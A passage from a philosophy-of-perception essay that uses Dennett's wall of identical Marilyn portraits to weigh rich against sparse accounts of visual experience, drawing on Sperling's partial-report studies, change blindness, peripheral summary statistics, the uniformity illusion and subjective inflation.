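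Stazicker replies to the comparison with shapes that a determinable is not just a list of alternatives. Red has a unity that "rectangular or triangular or circular" lacks, since shades of red differ only in hue, saturation and brightness. We could replace "red" with a long list of shades, but we can do something similar to any property. For example, a thing is square if and only if it is square or some impossible shape, and that does not make "square" a bad description of how it looks.

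Stazicker also argues for his view from the limits of eyesight. In a simplified example, a person's visual system responds to a line in the same way whether it is 9.996 or 10.004 centimetres long. The exact length makes no difference to her experience or to anything she does because of it, so there is no reason to include it in the content of her experience. Whether the length falls within a range of about 9.995 to 10.005 centimetres does make a difference, so the content is more plausibly that range.

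Stazicker argues that introspection cannot show that we see exact lengths, although many people would reply that it does. He considers a series of lines, each so close in length to the next that no neighbours look different, although the first and last plainly do. If a viewer experienced the same length for both lines in every neighbouring pair, she would experience the same length for the first and last lines too. The length she experiences must therefore differ between some neighbours. She cannot notice that difference, so introspection does not tell her exactly which lengths she experiences.

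This answers Block's comparison with shapes, but not his whole argument. Stazicker says the first and last lines look different because their ranges do not overlap, so no line could fit both. This cannot explain why the striped patch looks noticeably different with and without attention. If both experiences of the patch are accurate, both ranges include 22 per cent and so overlap. This does not contradict Stazicker's rule, which he intends for things seen side by side, and he allows that people may sometimes tell things apart in other ways. But he needs another explanation of the difference that attention makes. Du (2025), in *The Unity and Plurality of Vague Perception*, also argues that determinable contents fail to capture what vague experiences are like.

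Block and Stazicker both accept that perception can have indeterminate contents, which is the point that matters most for the hen and the wallpaper. They disagree about whether such contents fully account for how things look.

### "Hundreds" and "identical"

The visitor's report that she sees hundreds of identical Marilyns does not specify an exact number. It would be just as accurate if the wall had 300 portraits or 700. Her experience does not give an exact number, so the need to get the number right is not a reason to think her brain contains a copy of each portrait. But this does not show that there are no copies.

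It also leaves open whether she sees each portrait. If 20 rows of 20 portraits cover a wall four metres wide, each portrait is 20 centimetres wide, or nearly four degrees of visual angle from three metres away. Near the centre of her gaze she can easily attend to one portrait rather than its neighbour, so Dretske's description fits. In the same glance, she may be unable to single out a portrait near the edge of her vision, so Tye's description may fit better there.

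Unlike "hundreds", the word "identical" does not leave open a range of cases, and a single portrait with a moustache would make it false. People use such words with some tolerance, as when we say that two friends are the same height without meaning to the millimetre. Nobody would call the visitor wrong because of a stray speck of ink, but a moustache is well outside that tolerance. Her experience therefore leaves the exact number of portraits open but commits her to their all being identical, though she has not checked every one.

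An experience can also definitely represent things as the same without representing them in much detail. Two distant banners can look identical to someone too far away to read either. Likewise, the visitor's experience could represent all the portraits on the wall as matching while representing very little about what most of them look like.

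## Whether the experience is as detailed as it seems

The faulty inference assumes that the visitor is right when she says she sees hundreds of Marilyns. Dennett attacks the step from her experience to her brain state, but this assumption is also open to doubt. People are poor judges of how much they take in at a glance, so her experience may be much sparser than she thinks.

Ned Block, who defended mental pictures against Dennett, thinks such experiences are *rich*, meaning that when the visitor glances at the wall, more things look some specific way to her than she can report or think about at that moment. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), he says that experience overflows *cognitive access*, which is the availability of what she perceives for thinking, deciding and speaking.

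On the *sparse* view, the visitor experiences specific detail only in the few things she attends to, and she is wrong when she thinks her experience contains more. People who hold this "grand illusion" view often compare the apparent detail to the light in a refrigerator. *We See More Than We Can Report* (2014), which takes Block's side, explains that the light seems to be always on because it is on each time someone opens the door. Likewise, every portrait the visitor checks looks sharp because checking it means looking at it, so she assumes that all of them looked sharp all along.

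The psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë have also used the refrigerator comparison, but Noë denies that ordinary people are under an illusion. On this third view, seeing is something a person does with her eyes, head and attention. The wall seems detailed to the visitor, and the detail seems to be on the wall, where she can see any of it with a glance. She has made no mistake, because she never supposed that she had it all in her head at once. Theorists go wrong when they describe her experience as a complete picture and then find no such picture.

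### Reading one row out of three

People who see a set of letters for a fraction of a second usually insist that they saw more than they can remember. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, found a way to test this claim without requiring them to recall the whole set. He compared the method to a school examination, in which the examiner asks about a few topics and estimates from the answers how much the student knows about the rest.

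Sperling showed five trained observers cards of symbols for 50 milliseconds each. When he asked them to write down everything on a card, they got an average of about 4.3 symbols right. This number changed little whether the card had six symbols or twelve, and longer exposures of up to half a second did not increase it. He then used cards with three rows of four symbols and asked for only one row, which he indicated with a high, middle or low tone. The tone sounded just as the card went dark, so the observers could not know in advance which row to look at.

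Observers got about three of the four symbols right, whichever row the tone indicated. Sperling multiplied the average score by three and concluded that 9.1 of the twelve symbols were available to them when the tone sounded, more than twice as many as they could write down from the whole card. But when the tone came a second late, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, or 4.6 of the twelve symbols.

Block builds his argument for overflow on this result:

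1. When the tone sounds, the observer's brain still has enough information to identify about three letters in each row.
2. This information is part of her conscious experience of the letters.
3. Working memory, the system that holds things ready for thought and report, has room for only about four items.
4. So she consciously experiences more specific letters than she can access.

Block relies on letters that have already vanished because it would be no surprise if the retina took in more than working memory can hold. On his view, the observer could have reported any one of the letters but not all of them, just as anyone can win a lottery that not everyone can win.

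Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Block's evidence for it is that observers keep saying they were briefly conscious of all the letters. Dennett and the psychologist Michael Cohen reply that the brain stores the identities of the letters unconsciously until the tone directs attention to one row. On one version of this reply, the observer is conscious only of a grid of letter-like things before the tone. Block objects that there is no independent evidence for such a detailed unconscious store.

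Observers' reports do not settle this, because "I saw all the letters" has two meanings. In *Perception and Iconic Memory* (2011), the philosopher Ian Phillips calls an observer's experience *generic* if she saw every item as something letter-like, and *specific* if she saw each as a particular letter, such as an A or a K. Generic experience has indeterminate content, like seeing many speckles but no definite number. Phillips doubts that most observers have this distinction in mind when they describe what they saw. Block finds it hard to understand what it would be like to see a grid of letters that have no specific shapes.

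### False letters in the other rows

Sid Kouider and his colleagues propose that awareness can be partial. A person may be conscious of some strokes and corners of a letter without being conscious of which letter it is, and her expectations then make it seem that she sees a whole letter. In *Perceptual illusions in brief visual presentations* (2009), de Gardelle, Sackur and Kouider tested this idea by adding false letters to a display like Sperling's.

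Their observers saw three rows of four characters for half a second, followed by a mask (a pattern that makes the characters harder to see) and a tone. Sometimes one of the characters was a rotated or flipped letter or an ornamental symbol. On some trials, after reporting the row that the tone indicated, observers also clicked on every character they thought had been in the display. They reliably recognised the ornamental symbols in all the rows, but the altered letters only in the row they had just reported. In the other rows they sometimes mistook a rotated R for an ordinary R. De Gardelle and colleagues conclude that people reconstruct letters from partial information, and that the feeling of seeing them all is an illusion.

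Block replies that the low contrast and the mask had destroyed most of the memory that his argument depends on. Observers got only 1.47 of the four characters right in the row they reported, or 4.4 of the twelve overall, which is hardly more than working memory can hold. He adds that the illusion accounted for errors at a rate of only 10 to 15 per cent. The first reply is strong, because with so little information left, the experiment could not have revealed overflow even if overflow is real. The second reply shows that the illusion is only part of the explanation, but the illusion still occurred. An observer who seems to see an R that was never there is reporting a detail that came partly from her expectations, and she cannot tell it apart from the details that her eyes supplied.

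In a conference poster, *Capturing appearance reveals illusory letters in visual crowding*, Sayim, Koechli and Melnik (2025) report illusory letters in crowded displays, where neighbouring shapes make each other harder to recognise. They point out that experimenters usually tell people to expect letters, which restricts the answers people can give and may also influence what they see.

### Whether the tone changes what people see

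Sperling added up reports from different trials, some about the top row and some about the others. Phillips argues that this is legitimate only if the observer would have experienced the letters the same way whichever tone had sounded. An examiner similarly assumes that a question does not give the student the knowledge it tests. If hearing a question about Portugal caused the student to know about it, the examiner could not use her answer to estimate what she knew beforehand.

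The tone might affect how the letters look even though it comes after they have gone, because later events can affect how earlier ones look, as in the case of the red spot that seems to turn green before the green flash. Phillips collects other examples. A shape that is easy to see on its own can become invisible if another shape follows it 50 to 100 milliseconds later. When two dots move towards each other, meet and move apart, people can see them either pass through each other or bounce. A sound makes people more likely to see a bounce, even if it comes 150 milliseconds after the dots meet. In one study of tilted lines, a picture interfered most with the line when it appeared 300 milliseconds after the line, or about 600 milliseconds after when people saw the relevant part of the picture as background. Sperling's tones stop giving much advantage after about 300 milliseconds, which is within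 the range of these effects.

So the tone might affect which letters the observer sees as specific letters. After a high tone, she would have a specific experience of three letters in the top row and a generic experience of the rest, while after a low tone the three specific letters would be in the bottom row. No single experience would include nine specific letters, and adding up the reports would combine parts of separate experiences.

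This reply seems to require the brain to delay an experience until it has processed the tone, and Dennett had cited reaction times as evidence against such delays. Phillips suggests that the brain might delay only some aspects of an experience, so a person could react quickly to an object before experiencing its details. He also describes a theory that requires no delay, in which the basic units of experience are stretches of time rather than instants. Whether someone is walking or running at an instant depends on what her legs do over a longer period, and what she sees at an instant might likewise depend on a longer period.

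Phillips claims only that nobody has ruled out that the tone works like this, and that Sperling's result therefore does not establish overflow. That seems right. He accepts that information about most of the letters lasts until the tone sounds, but denies that this makes the information conscious.

### Cues that come a second late

A cue that still works after a second or more comes too late for the effects Phillips describes to explain it. Landman, Spekreijse and Lamme (2003), in *Large capacity storage of integrated objects before change blindness*, asked people to look for a change in the orientation of a rectangle between two displays separated by a blank grey interval of 1,600 milliseconds. A cue to the location of the possible change helped people throughout the interval, but not after it.

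Block describes later experiments by the same Amsterdam group, in which people saw eight rectangles for a quarter of a second. When the cue came one second after the rectangles vanished, people did as well as if they remembered seven of the eight. The figure fell to six when the cue came after two and a half seconds, and to five after four seconds. When the cue came only with the second display, the figure was four, the usual limit of working memory.

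Phillips agrees that the cue's effect on the original experience can't plausibly explain these results, but questions whether people's performance shows what they consciously saw. Sperling's participants named letters they said they had seen, whereas participants in these experiments pressed a button to say whether a rectangle had changed, and might have been guessing correctly from information that never became conscious. People with *blindsight*, caused by damage to the visual cortex, can correctly guess things about objects they say they cannot see.

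Block has two answers. In a version with coloured drawings, people who noticed a change also had to pick out the original drawing from four. By this stricter measure, they retained about four drawings when the cue came during the interval, but slightly more than one when it came with the second display. Block thinks unconscious guessing is a less plausible explanation of this result. His other answer is an experiment in which people judged the tilt of a striped patch they said they had not seen. They were right only slightly more than 55 per cent of the time, when chance was 50, so Block concludes that unconscious memory is too weak to hold five rectangles for four seconds. The comparison is not quite fair, because the rectangles were in plain view, whereas the experimenters had masked the patch to keep it out of consciousness, and the mask may also have weakened any unconscious trace of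 it.

Further results of this kind seem unlikely to settle the matter. Block described a "methodological puzzle" in 2007. To find out whether states that people cannot report are conscious, researchers start with clear cases of consciousness, which are cases people can report. They then have to decide whether the machinery for reporting is part of consciousness or only a means of telling others about it, which is what they wanted to find out. The evidence also allows intermediate positions. Masciari (2023), in *Subjectivity and Cognitive Science*, defends the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available for deciding, planning and reporting. He argues that experience is richer than the theory's supporters usually say, but less rich than Block says.

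### Changes that people miss

Defenders of the sparse view often appeal to *change blindness*, the failure to notice large changes in plain view. In the usual experiment, a picture appears for 200 to 600 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen, an altered copy of the picture, and another blank. The cycle repeats until the observer finds the difference or a minute has passed. In an example from Ronald Rensink's chapter *Change Blindness*, a statue stands in front of a wall that is lower in the altered copy. On average, people need more than 40 alternations to find the change, which takes more than eleven seconds even at the fastest speeds used. Once someone points out the difference, it seems hard to believe that anyone could miss it.

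To notice a change, a person has to represent the detail before it changes, keep that representation until the altered picture appears, and compare the two. She will miss the change if any of these steps fails, so missing it does not show that she never had a detailed representation of the wall.

Evidence suggests that the memory can exist and then disappear. In the experiment with the 1,600-millisecond interval, people could use a cue only before the second display appeared, which suggests that the new display replaced what they had stored. Sligte, Scholte and Lamme (2008) found that a flash of light left this kind of memory intact, while irrelevant patterns in the same place as the original items erased it completely. Altered pictures in a change blindness experiment also appear in exactly the same place as the originals.

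People can also store a detail but fail to compare it with what they see later. *The relationship between change detection and recognition of centrally attended objects* (2003) tested people who watched films in which an object changed. In almost all conditions, those who missed the change could recognise the object better than chance, and those who noticed the change recognised it no more accurately. Storing nothing about the object therefore cannot explain why people missed the change.

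Neither finding shows that the stored details were conscious. Block thinks people normally see the detail that changes, but do not categorise it in a way that would let them compare it with its replacement. A defender of the sparse view can accept all the claims about storage and comparison and still say the stored detail was unconscious. Change blindness is good evidence that people overestimate their ability to notice changes, but weak evidence about how much they experience and even weaker evidence about how much their brains represent.

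### Losing colour at the edges

Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020), in *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, studied 160 people as they looked around filmed scenes, such as an orchestra rehearsal, in virtual-reality headsets that tracked their eyes. On the last of five trials, the scene was in full colour for seven seconds. Over the next five seconds, the colour faded from everything outside a circle around the point of gaze. For the final eight seconds, only the circle, which moved with the eyes, was in colour. Each of four groups of 40 people saw a circle of a different radius.

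| Radius beyond which all colour was gone | Observers who did not notice |
|---|---|
| 10 degrees | 30 per cent |
| 17.5 degrees | 50 per cent |
| 25 degrees | 65 per cent |
| 32.5 degrees | 83 per cent |

Cohen and colleagues asked each person four increasingly pointed questions, ending with whether she had noticed anything different about the colours, then put her back in the scene and showed her the effect. The percentages count only people who answered no to every question and then confirmed that they had missed the effect. Everyone could see the grey edges once they knew about them, so the retina's limited sensitivity to colour cannot explain the result. When 20 people deliberately watched for the loss of colour, they could detect it out to a radius of about 37.5 degrees.

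A circle with a radius of ten degrees contains about 35 of the 400 portraits on the visitor's wall. If the result also holds for this wall, almost a third of visitors could look at it without noticing that the other 365 portraits had turned grey.

Cohen and colleagues favour something close to the view that these people had never experienced colour at the edges. They recognise, however, that a study which asks questions afterwards cannot strictly rule out that people were aware of the grey and forgot it, or were aware of it in a way they could not access. They add that the brain might supply the missing colour, in which case the edges would have continued to look coloured and the experience would have been inaccurate but not sparse. Of the people with the smallest circle, 70 per cent did notice, which they could not have done without some information about colour beyond ten degrees.

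*Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision* (Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster from members of the same group, addresses the conflict between these failures and the impression that the whole scene is colourful. It reports that memory for a scene enhances awareness of colour in peripheral vision. If so, what a person gets from one glance depends partly on what she already knows about the place.

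### What is left of the inference

If the sparse view is right, the visitor's report does not establish that her experience is detailed, and the inference fails at its first step. But this does not support the further claim that her brain state is sparse. The critics of overflow locate the detail outside experience. Dennett and Cohen hold that the identities of Sperling's letters are stored unconsciously, and Phillips agrees that the information persists there. On their accounts, a person who has a specific experience of four letters has a brain state that carries information about nine.

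O'Regan and Noë would accept that the wall looks detailed to the visitor, but they explain this by what she can do. She can look at any portrait and knows, in a practical way, how the view would change if she did. Her brain has to support that ability, but it need not represent the features of every portrait before she looks. On their view, the inference goes wrong earlier than Dennett said, at the step from how the wall seems to what her brain now represents about each portrait.

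Block's view is the most favourable to the inference, because it allows that the content of an experience can be as rich as it seems, but it leaves open the format of the representation. Sperling calculated that the 9.1 symbols available to his observers amounted to 40.6 bits of information. A list of symbols and their positions could carry that information, and so could a 10,000-bit array of 100 by 100 black or white cells. An observer could name three symbols from any row with either format, so the scores do not favour one over the other.

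Block does believe that perception has an *iconic*, roughly picture-like, format. But in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, Block (2023) treats this as a separate thesis about the structure of the vehicle and defends it with separate evidence. For evidence about the vehicle, Block cites a brain-scan study by the Amsterdam group, which found lasting activity, arranged by position in space, in visual area V4 while people remembered displays of this kind. The scans provide evidence about how the brain holds the information, which counts of correctly remembered letters cannot provide.

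Overflow also doesn't imply that the visitor experiences hundreds of sharp faces. Sperling's letters were more than a degree tall, on a card about twenty degrees wide, and his observers' eyes took in enough detail for them to tell most of the letters apart. The visitor's eyes didn't take in that much detail from the portraits at the far end of the wall. She may well experience more of the nearby portraits than she could describe, but overflow doesn't explain why the distant ones look like Marilyns to her.

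## How a summary can support the sight of a whole wall

Dennett explained the distant Marilyns with a label that the visitor's visual system extends to them from the portraits she sees clearly at the centre of her gaze. Vision scientists have studied another candidate, the summary statistic, which describes the light that reaches her eyes from the edge of her visual field. Her visual system could use both.

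### Knowing the average but not the members

Ariely (2001), in *Seeing Sets*, tested what people know about a group of similar objects after a short look. Two observers saw a set of 4, 8, 12 or 16 spots, in four sizes, for half a second, then a single test spot. In one task, they said whether the test spot had been in the set. They tended to reject sizes outside the set's range, but within the range they accepted absent sizes as readily as present ones, even with sets of four. The sizes differed by at least 18 per cent, about three times the smallest difference the observers could detect when all the spots in a set were the same size.

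The observers were much better at judging whether the test spot was larger or smaller than the set's average. They could detect differences of 6 to 12 per cent with the same sets, and adding more spots did not make the task harder.

Someone could pass one test and fail the other. Suppose, for example, that a set contains four circles that are 6, 8, 12 and 14 millimetres across, with an average of 10 millimetres. Someone who retained only the average and the range would know that a 16-millimetre circle was larger than average and had not been in the set. She could not tell that a 12-millimetre circle had been there and a 10-millimetre one had not. Circles of 6, 9, 11 and 14 millimetres would leave her with the same summary.

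A more ordinary explanation, that people average vague impressions of every circle, accounts for only part of the difference between the tasks. Someone with such impressions could still know the average well, because her errors would partly cancel out. If she misjudged each of 16 circles by about 12 per cent, independently, her error about the average would be only about 12 ÷ √16 = 3 per cent. In Ariely's simulation of an observer, an error of 12 per cent per circle was enough to explain the results for averages, but the failures to recognise members required an error of 40 per cent.

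It is less clear that the observers averaged the whole set. According to *Better than average*, which reports experiments and simulations, people could achieve the known results by attending to a few items. This does not prove that they do. If they do, their knowledge of the average is a generalisation from a sample, much like the visitor's conclusion about the wall.

Under either explanation, the brain may still have registered the individual sizes. Some process has to respond to at least several of the circles before their sizes can be averaged. Ariely speculates that the visual system discards the individual sizes once it has the summary. If so, an early state had the detail and a later one did not, so how much detail the brain represents depends on which state is meant.

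Chong and Treisman (2003) applied the idea to whole scenes. A person can tell apart the greens of two leaves on a tree if she attends to them, but otherwise she retains only a general impression of varied greens. They suggested that the complete scene we seem to experience may be an illusion based on occasional detailed samples and statistics of this kind. But averages of size or colour are not enough to explain how we see the wallpaper, because a wall of Marilyns and a wall of similar blobs would have the same averages.

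### Texture statistics

A more elaborate summary can include some information about shape. Benjamin Balas, Lisa Nakano and Ruth Rosenholtz proposed in 2009 that vision away from the centre of gaze represents the image as a texture. *Flexible contextual modulation of naturalistic texture perception in peripheral vision* calls this approach the most influential model of peripheral vision. In *Demystifying visual awareness*, Rosenholtz (2020) explains how it works.

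The model first computes a set of maps. Each map records how strongly the image matches one kind of feature, such as a vertical edge of a certain size, at every position. These maps resemble the responses of neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex, where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. The model then multiplies pairs of maps, position by position. Finally, it averages each product over a *pooling region*, a patch of the visual field within which the averaging discards exact positions. Pooling regions get larger in proportion to their distance from the centre of gaze.

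A pooling region with only four positions shows what the multiplication preserves. Each position is marked 1 if a stroke is present there and 0 if not.

| What is in the region | Vertical strokes | Horizontal strokes | Average of each map | Average product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses at positions 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Separate strokes | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
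| Crosses at positions 2 and 4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The simple averages are the same in every row. The average product distinguishes crosses from separate strokes, because it is above zero only if both strokes occur in the same place. But it does not show where the crosses are.

The full model uses many more statistics, taken from an earlier model of how textures look. They include the distribution of light and dark, how the brightness of one point relates to that of nearby points, and how edges of different tilts and sizes occur together at neighbouring positions. So a region's summary can contain a lot of information about what sort of thing is there while losing the exact arrangement.

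Pooling regions in such models are often about half as wide as their distance from the centre of gaze, so a region eight degrees from the centre is about as wide as one of the visitor's portraits. A circular region twenty degrees out, just over a metre along the wall, would be ten degrees wide and cover the area of six or seven portraits. Its summary could record that certain curves and edges occur together and repeat at a regular spacing, but not which eye belongs with which mouth.

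If the summaries from different parts of the wall fit a single repeating pattern, her visual system has some evidence that the wall is the same throughout, even if it has not recognised the distant faces. This could be how it receives "no sign" that the other blobs are different. But the evidence would be weak. At 40,000 pixels per portrait, a 100-pixel moustache is only about 0.04 per cent of such a region, so it would hardly change the summary.

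### Images that differ but look the same

If vision keeps only these statistics at the edge, two images with the same statistics should look the same there, even if their details are in different places. Physically different stimuli that a person cannot tell apart are called *metamers*. In 2011, Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli tried to make metamers of photographs. A computer measured the statistics in every pooling region of a photograph, then adjusted random noise until its statistics matched. Shapes away from the centre of the resulting images were visibly scrambled if one looked straight at them. But people who kept their eyes on the centre could not tell two such images apart, as long as the pooling regions were no wider than about half their distance from the centre of gaze.

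However, this comparison was between two artificial images, which might both lack something that the original photograph has. They could then look like each other without looking like the photograph. Wallis and colleagues (2019), in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*, asked people to compare the artificial images with the originals. People could easily tell them apart when the pooling regions were half as wide as their distance from the centre, and the regions had to be much smaller before the difference disappeared. Scrambling was also easier to see in pictures with distinct objects and boundaries than in pictures of things like grass or gravel. Wallis and colleagues suggested that a better account might have to include how vision divides a scene into objects.

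So people have more information about the edge of a scene than the larger regions would preserve. It is hard to guess how much more the visitor has, because her wall repeats like a texture but is made up of framed faces.

Metamers also don't show where in the visual system information is lost. When two images look the same to a person, the difference between them has been lost somewhere before her judgement, but her retinas still respond to them differently, and several later stages may too.

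### A few details and a summary of the rest

In *What is the bandwidth of perceptual experience?* (2016), Michael Cohen, Daniel Dennett and Nancy Kanwisher used such findings to explain why a glance seems to take in so much. They proposed that a person perceives a few attended things in detail and the rest of the scene as summary statistics. The summaries cover the whole visual field, so the visitor is right that she sees something everywhere on the wall, and would be wrong only if she thought she saw every part of it in detail.

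One objection is that a summary contains no particular portraits, while the visitor seems to see particular portraits along the whole wall. *Phenomenological Skepticism Reconsidered*, which draws on the philosopher Edmund Husserl, suggests a reply, although it criticizes Dennett's own description of the case. It denies that we seem to see hundreds of Marilyns equally well. The ones straight ahead look clear, and the others become less distinct towards the sides until we cannot tell them apart. If the wall looks like that, a summary has much less to explain.

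Not everyone agrees that vision looks less detailed towards its edges. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani (2026), in *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?*, say that appearance seems "strikingly uniform", and that someone looking at the sea does not see the waves gradually disappear towards the edges of her vision. Introspection is a poor way to settle this, because it is hard to examine the edge of one's vision without looking at it.

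*An embarrassment of richnesses* raises a different problem, which is that people may experience a change without noticing it. When observers in virtual reality missed the loss of colour at the edges, their attention may have been too narrow for them to notice a real change in their own experience. Tests with metamers are less open to this objection, because the participants know there may be a difference and are looking for it. Even so, someone who follows Block could say that the two images produced different experiences and that the difference was lost before the person could compare them. The proposal is therefore better supported as an account of what the visitor can tell about the wall than as a complete account of how it looks to her.

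### When the edge comes to look like the centre

Summaries of the edge do not explain why the distant portraits look like the ones in the middle. The closest laboratory version of this effect is the uniformity illusion. In *The Uniformity Illusion*, Otten and colleagues (2017) showed people displays in which the centre differed from the surroundings. For example, the lines in the centre might all have the same tilt while those around them had other tilts. People kept their eyes on the middle of the screen and clicked if the whole display came to look uniform. They usually clicked within a few seconds, although nothing on the screen had changed.

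| Feature that differed | Small difference: trials with illusion (average time) | Large difference: trials with illusion (average time) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 93 per cent (1.6 s) | 89 per cent (2.0 s) |
| Tilt of lines | 86 per cent (1.3 s) | 72 per cent (2.5 s) |
| Brightness | 95 per cent (0.8 s) | 70 per cent (1.6 s) |
| Shade of blue | 96 per cent (0.8 s) | 51 per cent (2.7 s) |
| Speed of moving dots | 94 per cent (4.9 s) | 82 per cent (5.5 s) |
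| Identity of letters | 95 per cent (1.6 s) | 82 per cent (2.1 s) |
| Regularity of a pattern | 94 per cent (1.3 s) | 33 per cent (5.1 s) |

Each experiment had only 8 to 12 participants, but the effect was large and occurred with every feature. The effect was weaker when the difference was larger, so the actual surroundings still had some influence on what people saw.

People might have clicked because they expected uniformity, without any change in how the display looked. To test this, Otten and colleagues asked people in a further experiment to report what was at the edge and rate their confidence. When the edge contained only Xs and the centre was empty, people reported mixed letters at the edge on 14 per cent of trials. With mixed letters in the centre, they did so on 63 per cent of trials, and were as confident when wrong as when right. When the edge contained mixed letters and the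 centre contained Xs, people reported Xs at the edge on 81 per cent of trials, but with less confidence than when they saw the mixed letters correctly.

When the letters are mixed, there is no single letter in the centre to copy. The brain might duplicate the whole patch of letters, or it might extend only the information that the letters vary, which is a fact about the set. Beatson and colleagues treat it as an open question whether individual elements or summaries spread outwards in such illusions.

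They also describe work with faces, which is closer to the wallpaper. Fatma Zoghlami and Matteo Toscani showed people arrays of faces and asked them to match the expression of one at the edge. The expression of the face people were looking at biased their matches. In an earlier experiment with shaded objects, the brightness of the point people looked at affected how bright another part of the same object appeared, but not when they looked at a point outside the object. A clear border around the centre also disrupts the uniformity illusion. The visitor's portraits may have frames or borders, so we can't assume that the illusion would occur on her wall.

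Uniform patterns can look uneven. In the *honeycomb illusion*, small lines at the corners of a grid are present everywhere but seem to vanish away from the centre of gaze. Bertamini, Oletto and Contemori (2024), in *The Role of Uniform Textures in Making Texture Elements Visible*, found that a uniform texture did not help people see the lines further out, compared with a texture that had different lines in its central region. What people see at the centre of gaze does not always determine how the edge of vision looks, even when it would be a good guide.

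The uniformity illusion also differs from the wallpaper in its timing. The visitor sees Marilyns within a second or so, while the illusion often takes longer and requires people to hold their eyes still. Beatson and colleagues suggest that the boundary between the centre and its surroundings slows the illusion. At a conference in 2026, Toscani and others presented a version without such a boundary, in which dots at the edge seemed to be joined by lines, like those in the centre, after one second. The signal from the edge may also have to fade first, as unchanging things at the edge of vision often do when the eyes stay still.

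### Which tilt leaves an aftereffect

In the uniformity illusion, the edge looks as detailed as the centre, but this could happen whether or not the brain copies detail from the centre to the edge. Otten and colleagues say they cannot tell from their experiments whether the brain actively fills in the edge or passively assumes that it is like the centre. The passive assumption requires only that the brain lose the information that distinguishes the edge from the centre.

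Suárez-Pinilla, Seth and Roseboom (2018), in *The Illusion of Uniformity Does Not Depend on the Primary Visual Cortex*, ran a version of Dennett's test by effects. They used the tilt aftereffect: after a person looks at a tilted pattern, an upright one seems to tilt the other way. The effect is specific to a place in the visual field, so it can show what tilt the visual system has been responding to there.

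People looked at the middle of a grid of small striped patches for up to three minutes per block. In half the blocks, the central patches all tilted 15 degrees clockwise. The patches around them had various tilts, and two critical ones, 12 degrees to the left and right of the centre of gaze, tilted 15 degrees anticlockwise. (The other blocks reversed these directions.) When the illusion occurred, all the patches, including the critical ones, seemed to tilt clockwise. Then the grid vanished, and people judged the tilt of single patches in the two critical places. An upright patch should seem to tilt anticlockwise if the brain had adapted to the tilt that people saw, and clockwise if it had adapted to the tilt on the screen.

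Among the 23 people in this analysis, the aftereffect shifted the orientation that looked upright by about 1.2 degrees between the two kinds of block, in the direction expected from the physical tilt on the screen.

People had seen the illusion for only about 27 per cent of the time, which might have been too short to produce an aftereffect. To check this, the same people did a second session in which the patches at the edge really took on the central tilt, at the times when each person had reported the illusion in the first session. Now the shift was about 0.5 degrees in the opposite direction. The same exposure to the central tilt therefore had an effect when the tilt was real but not when it was illusory. The evidence for this is moderate, with the results about 7.5 times as likely if the two sessions differed in the predicted way as if they did not. In line with this, people who saw the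 illusion for longer did not show an aftereffect closer to the illusory tilt, while longer exposure to real uniformity did make a difference.

This is evidence against the idea that the central tilt is copied at the stage that produces the aftereffect, which researchers usually place in V1. It also shows that a person's visual system can keep registering one tilt while she sees another. Anyone who inferred from her uniform experience that V1 was in a uniform state would in this case have underestimated the variety there.

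Copies could still exist at a later stage. Beatson and colleagues describe the result as evidence that the illusion arises beyond both V1 and V2, the next visual area. Suárez-Pinilla and colleagues exclude only V1, noting that other experiments have found activity in V2 related to the filling-in of textures. The result is also limited to tilt. *Afterimage of perceptually filled-in surface* reports that neon colour spreading, the illusion of a coloured glow, can leave an afterimage of the illusory surface itself.

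The uniformity illusion may leave traces of its own for colour and size. Beatson and colleagues report that Otten, Fitzmaurice and Pinto (2026) waited until people saw the illusion and then changed the centre to match the real surroundings. This made the whole display uniform, but many people went on seeing the edge as it had looked during the illusion. The old appearance biased their attempts to reproduce the colour or size of what was at the edge, and it slowed their responses. So the illusion involves a state that lasts for several seconds and affects more than people's first report of the illusion. Either a separate value for every dot or one persistent label, such as "large dots out there", could have these effects. Telling them apart would require finding an effect that depends on the value at a particular place, as the tilt aftereffect does.

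### Lenient judgements about the edge

Brian Odegaard, Hakwan Lau and colleagues proposed a different explanation in *Inflation versus filling-in* (2018). On their account, people overestimate how well they see away from the centre of their vision, because a lenient judgement makes the poor signals from there seem better than they are. The brain therefore does not have to add any detail.

A person can report seeing a pattern more often without being better at detecting it. Suppose two people are asked whether a faint pattern is present. The first says yes on 69 per cent of trials with the pattern and 31 per cent of trials without it. The second says yes on 84 per cent and 50 per cent. Researchers measure sensitivity with *d′*, which is *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms), where *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. For the first person this is about 0.5 − (−0.5)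 = 1, and for the second it is about 1 − 0 = 1. They are equally good at telling the two kinds of trial apart, but the second is more lenient, meaning that she is readier to say she sees a pattern. Beatson and colleagues describe a 2015 experiment by Guillermo Solovey and others in which people were more lenient in this way about the edge of vision than about the centre, although their sensitivity was the same in both.

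The evidence about confidence is less consistent. Odegaard and his colleagues asked people to judge the tilt of a patch at the edge of vision, either alone or with two other patches beside it that made it harder to see. When people were wrong, they were more confident if the other patches were there. That study did not compare the edge with the centre, but Toscani, Mamassian and Valsecchi (2021) did in *Underconfidence in Peripheral Vision*. They showed one patch at the centre of gaze and another 30 degrees away, and asked people which of their two judgements they trusted more. When accuracy was equal, people trusted the central one more. Beatson and colleagues add that Odegaard's group has since found lower confidence at the edge in preliminary work, but that people sorting scenes into beaches, deserts, forests and mountains were overconfident about what they saw there. People may trust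 peripheral vision for tasks it is good at, rather than being overconfident in it generally.

Researchers also disagree about what inflation is supposed to explain. *Deflating inflation* objects that Lau and his colleagues assume experience seems as precise and complete as a snapshot. Its author, Abid, also argues that a change of criterion within perception would be the same as filling-in, while one after perception would have nothing to do with how things look. *Defending subjective inflation* replies that inflation and filling-in are at least different in principle. Inflation occurs when people's subjective ratings differ between conditions in which they perform equally well, and this could happen with or without filled-in detail.

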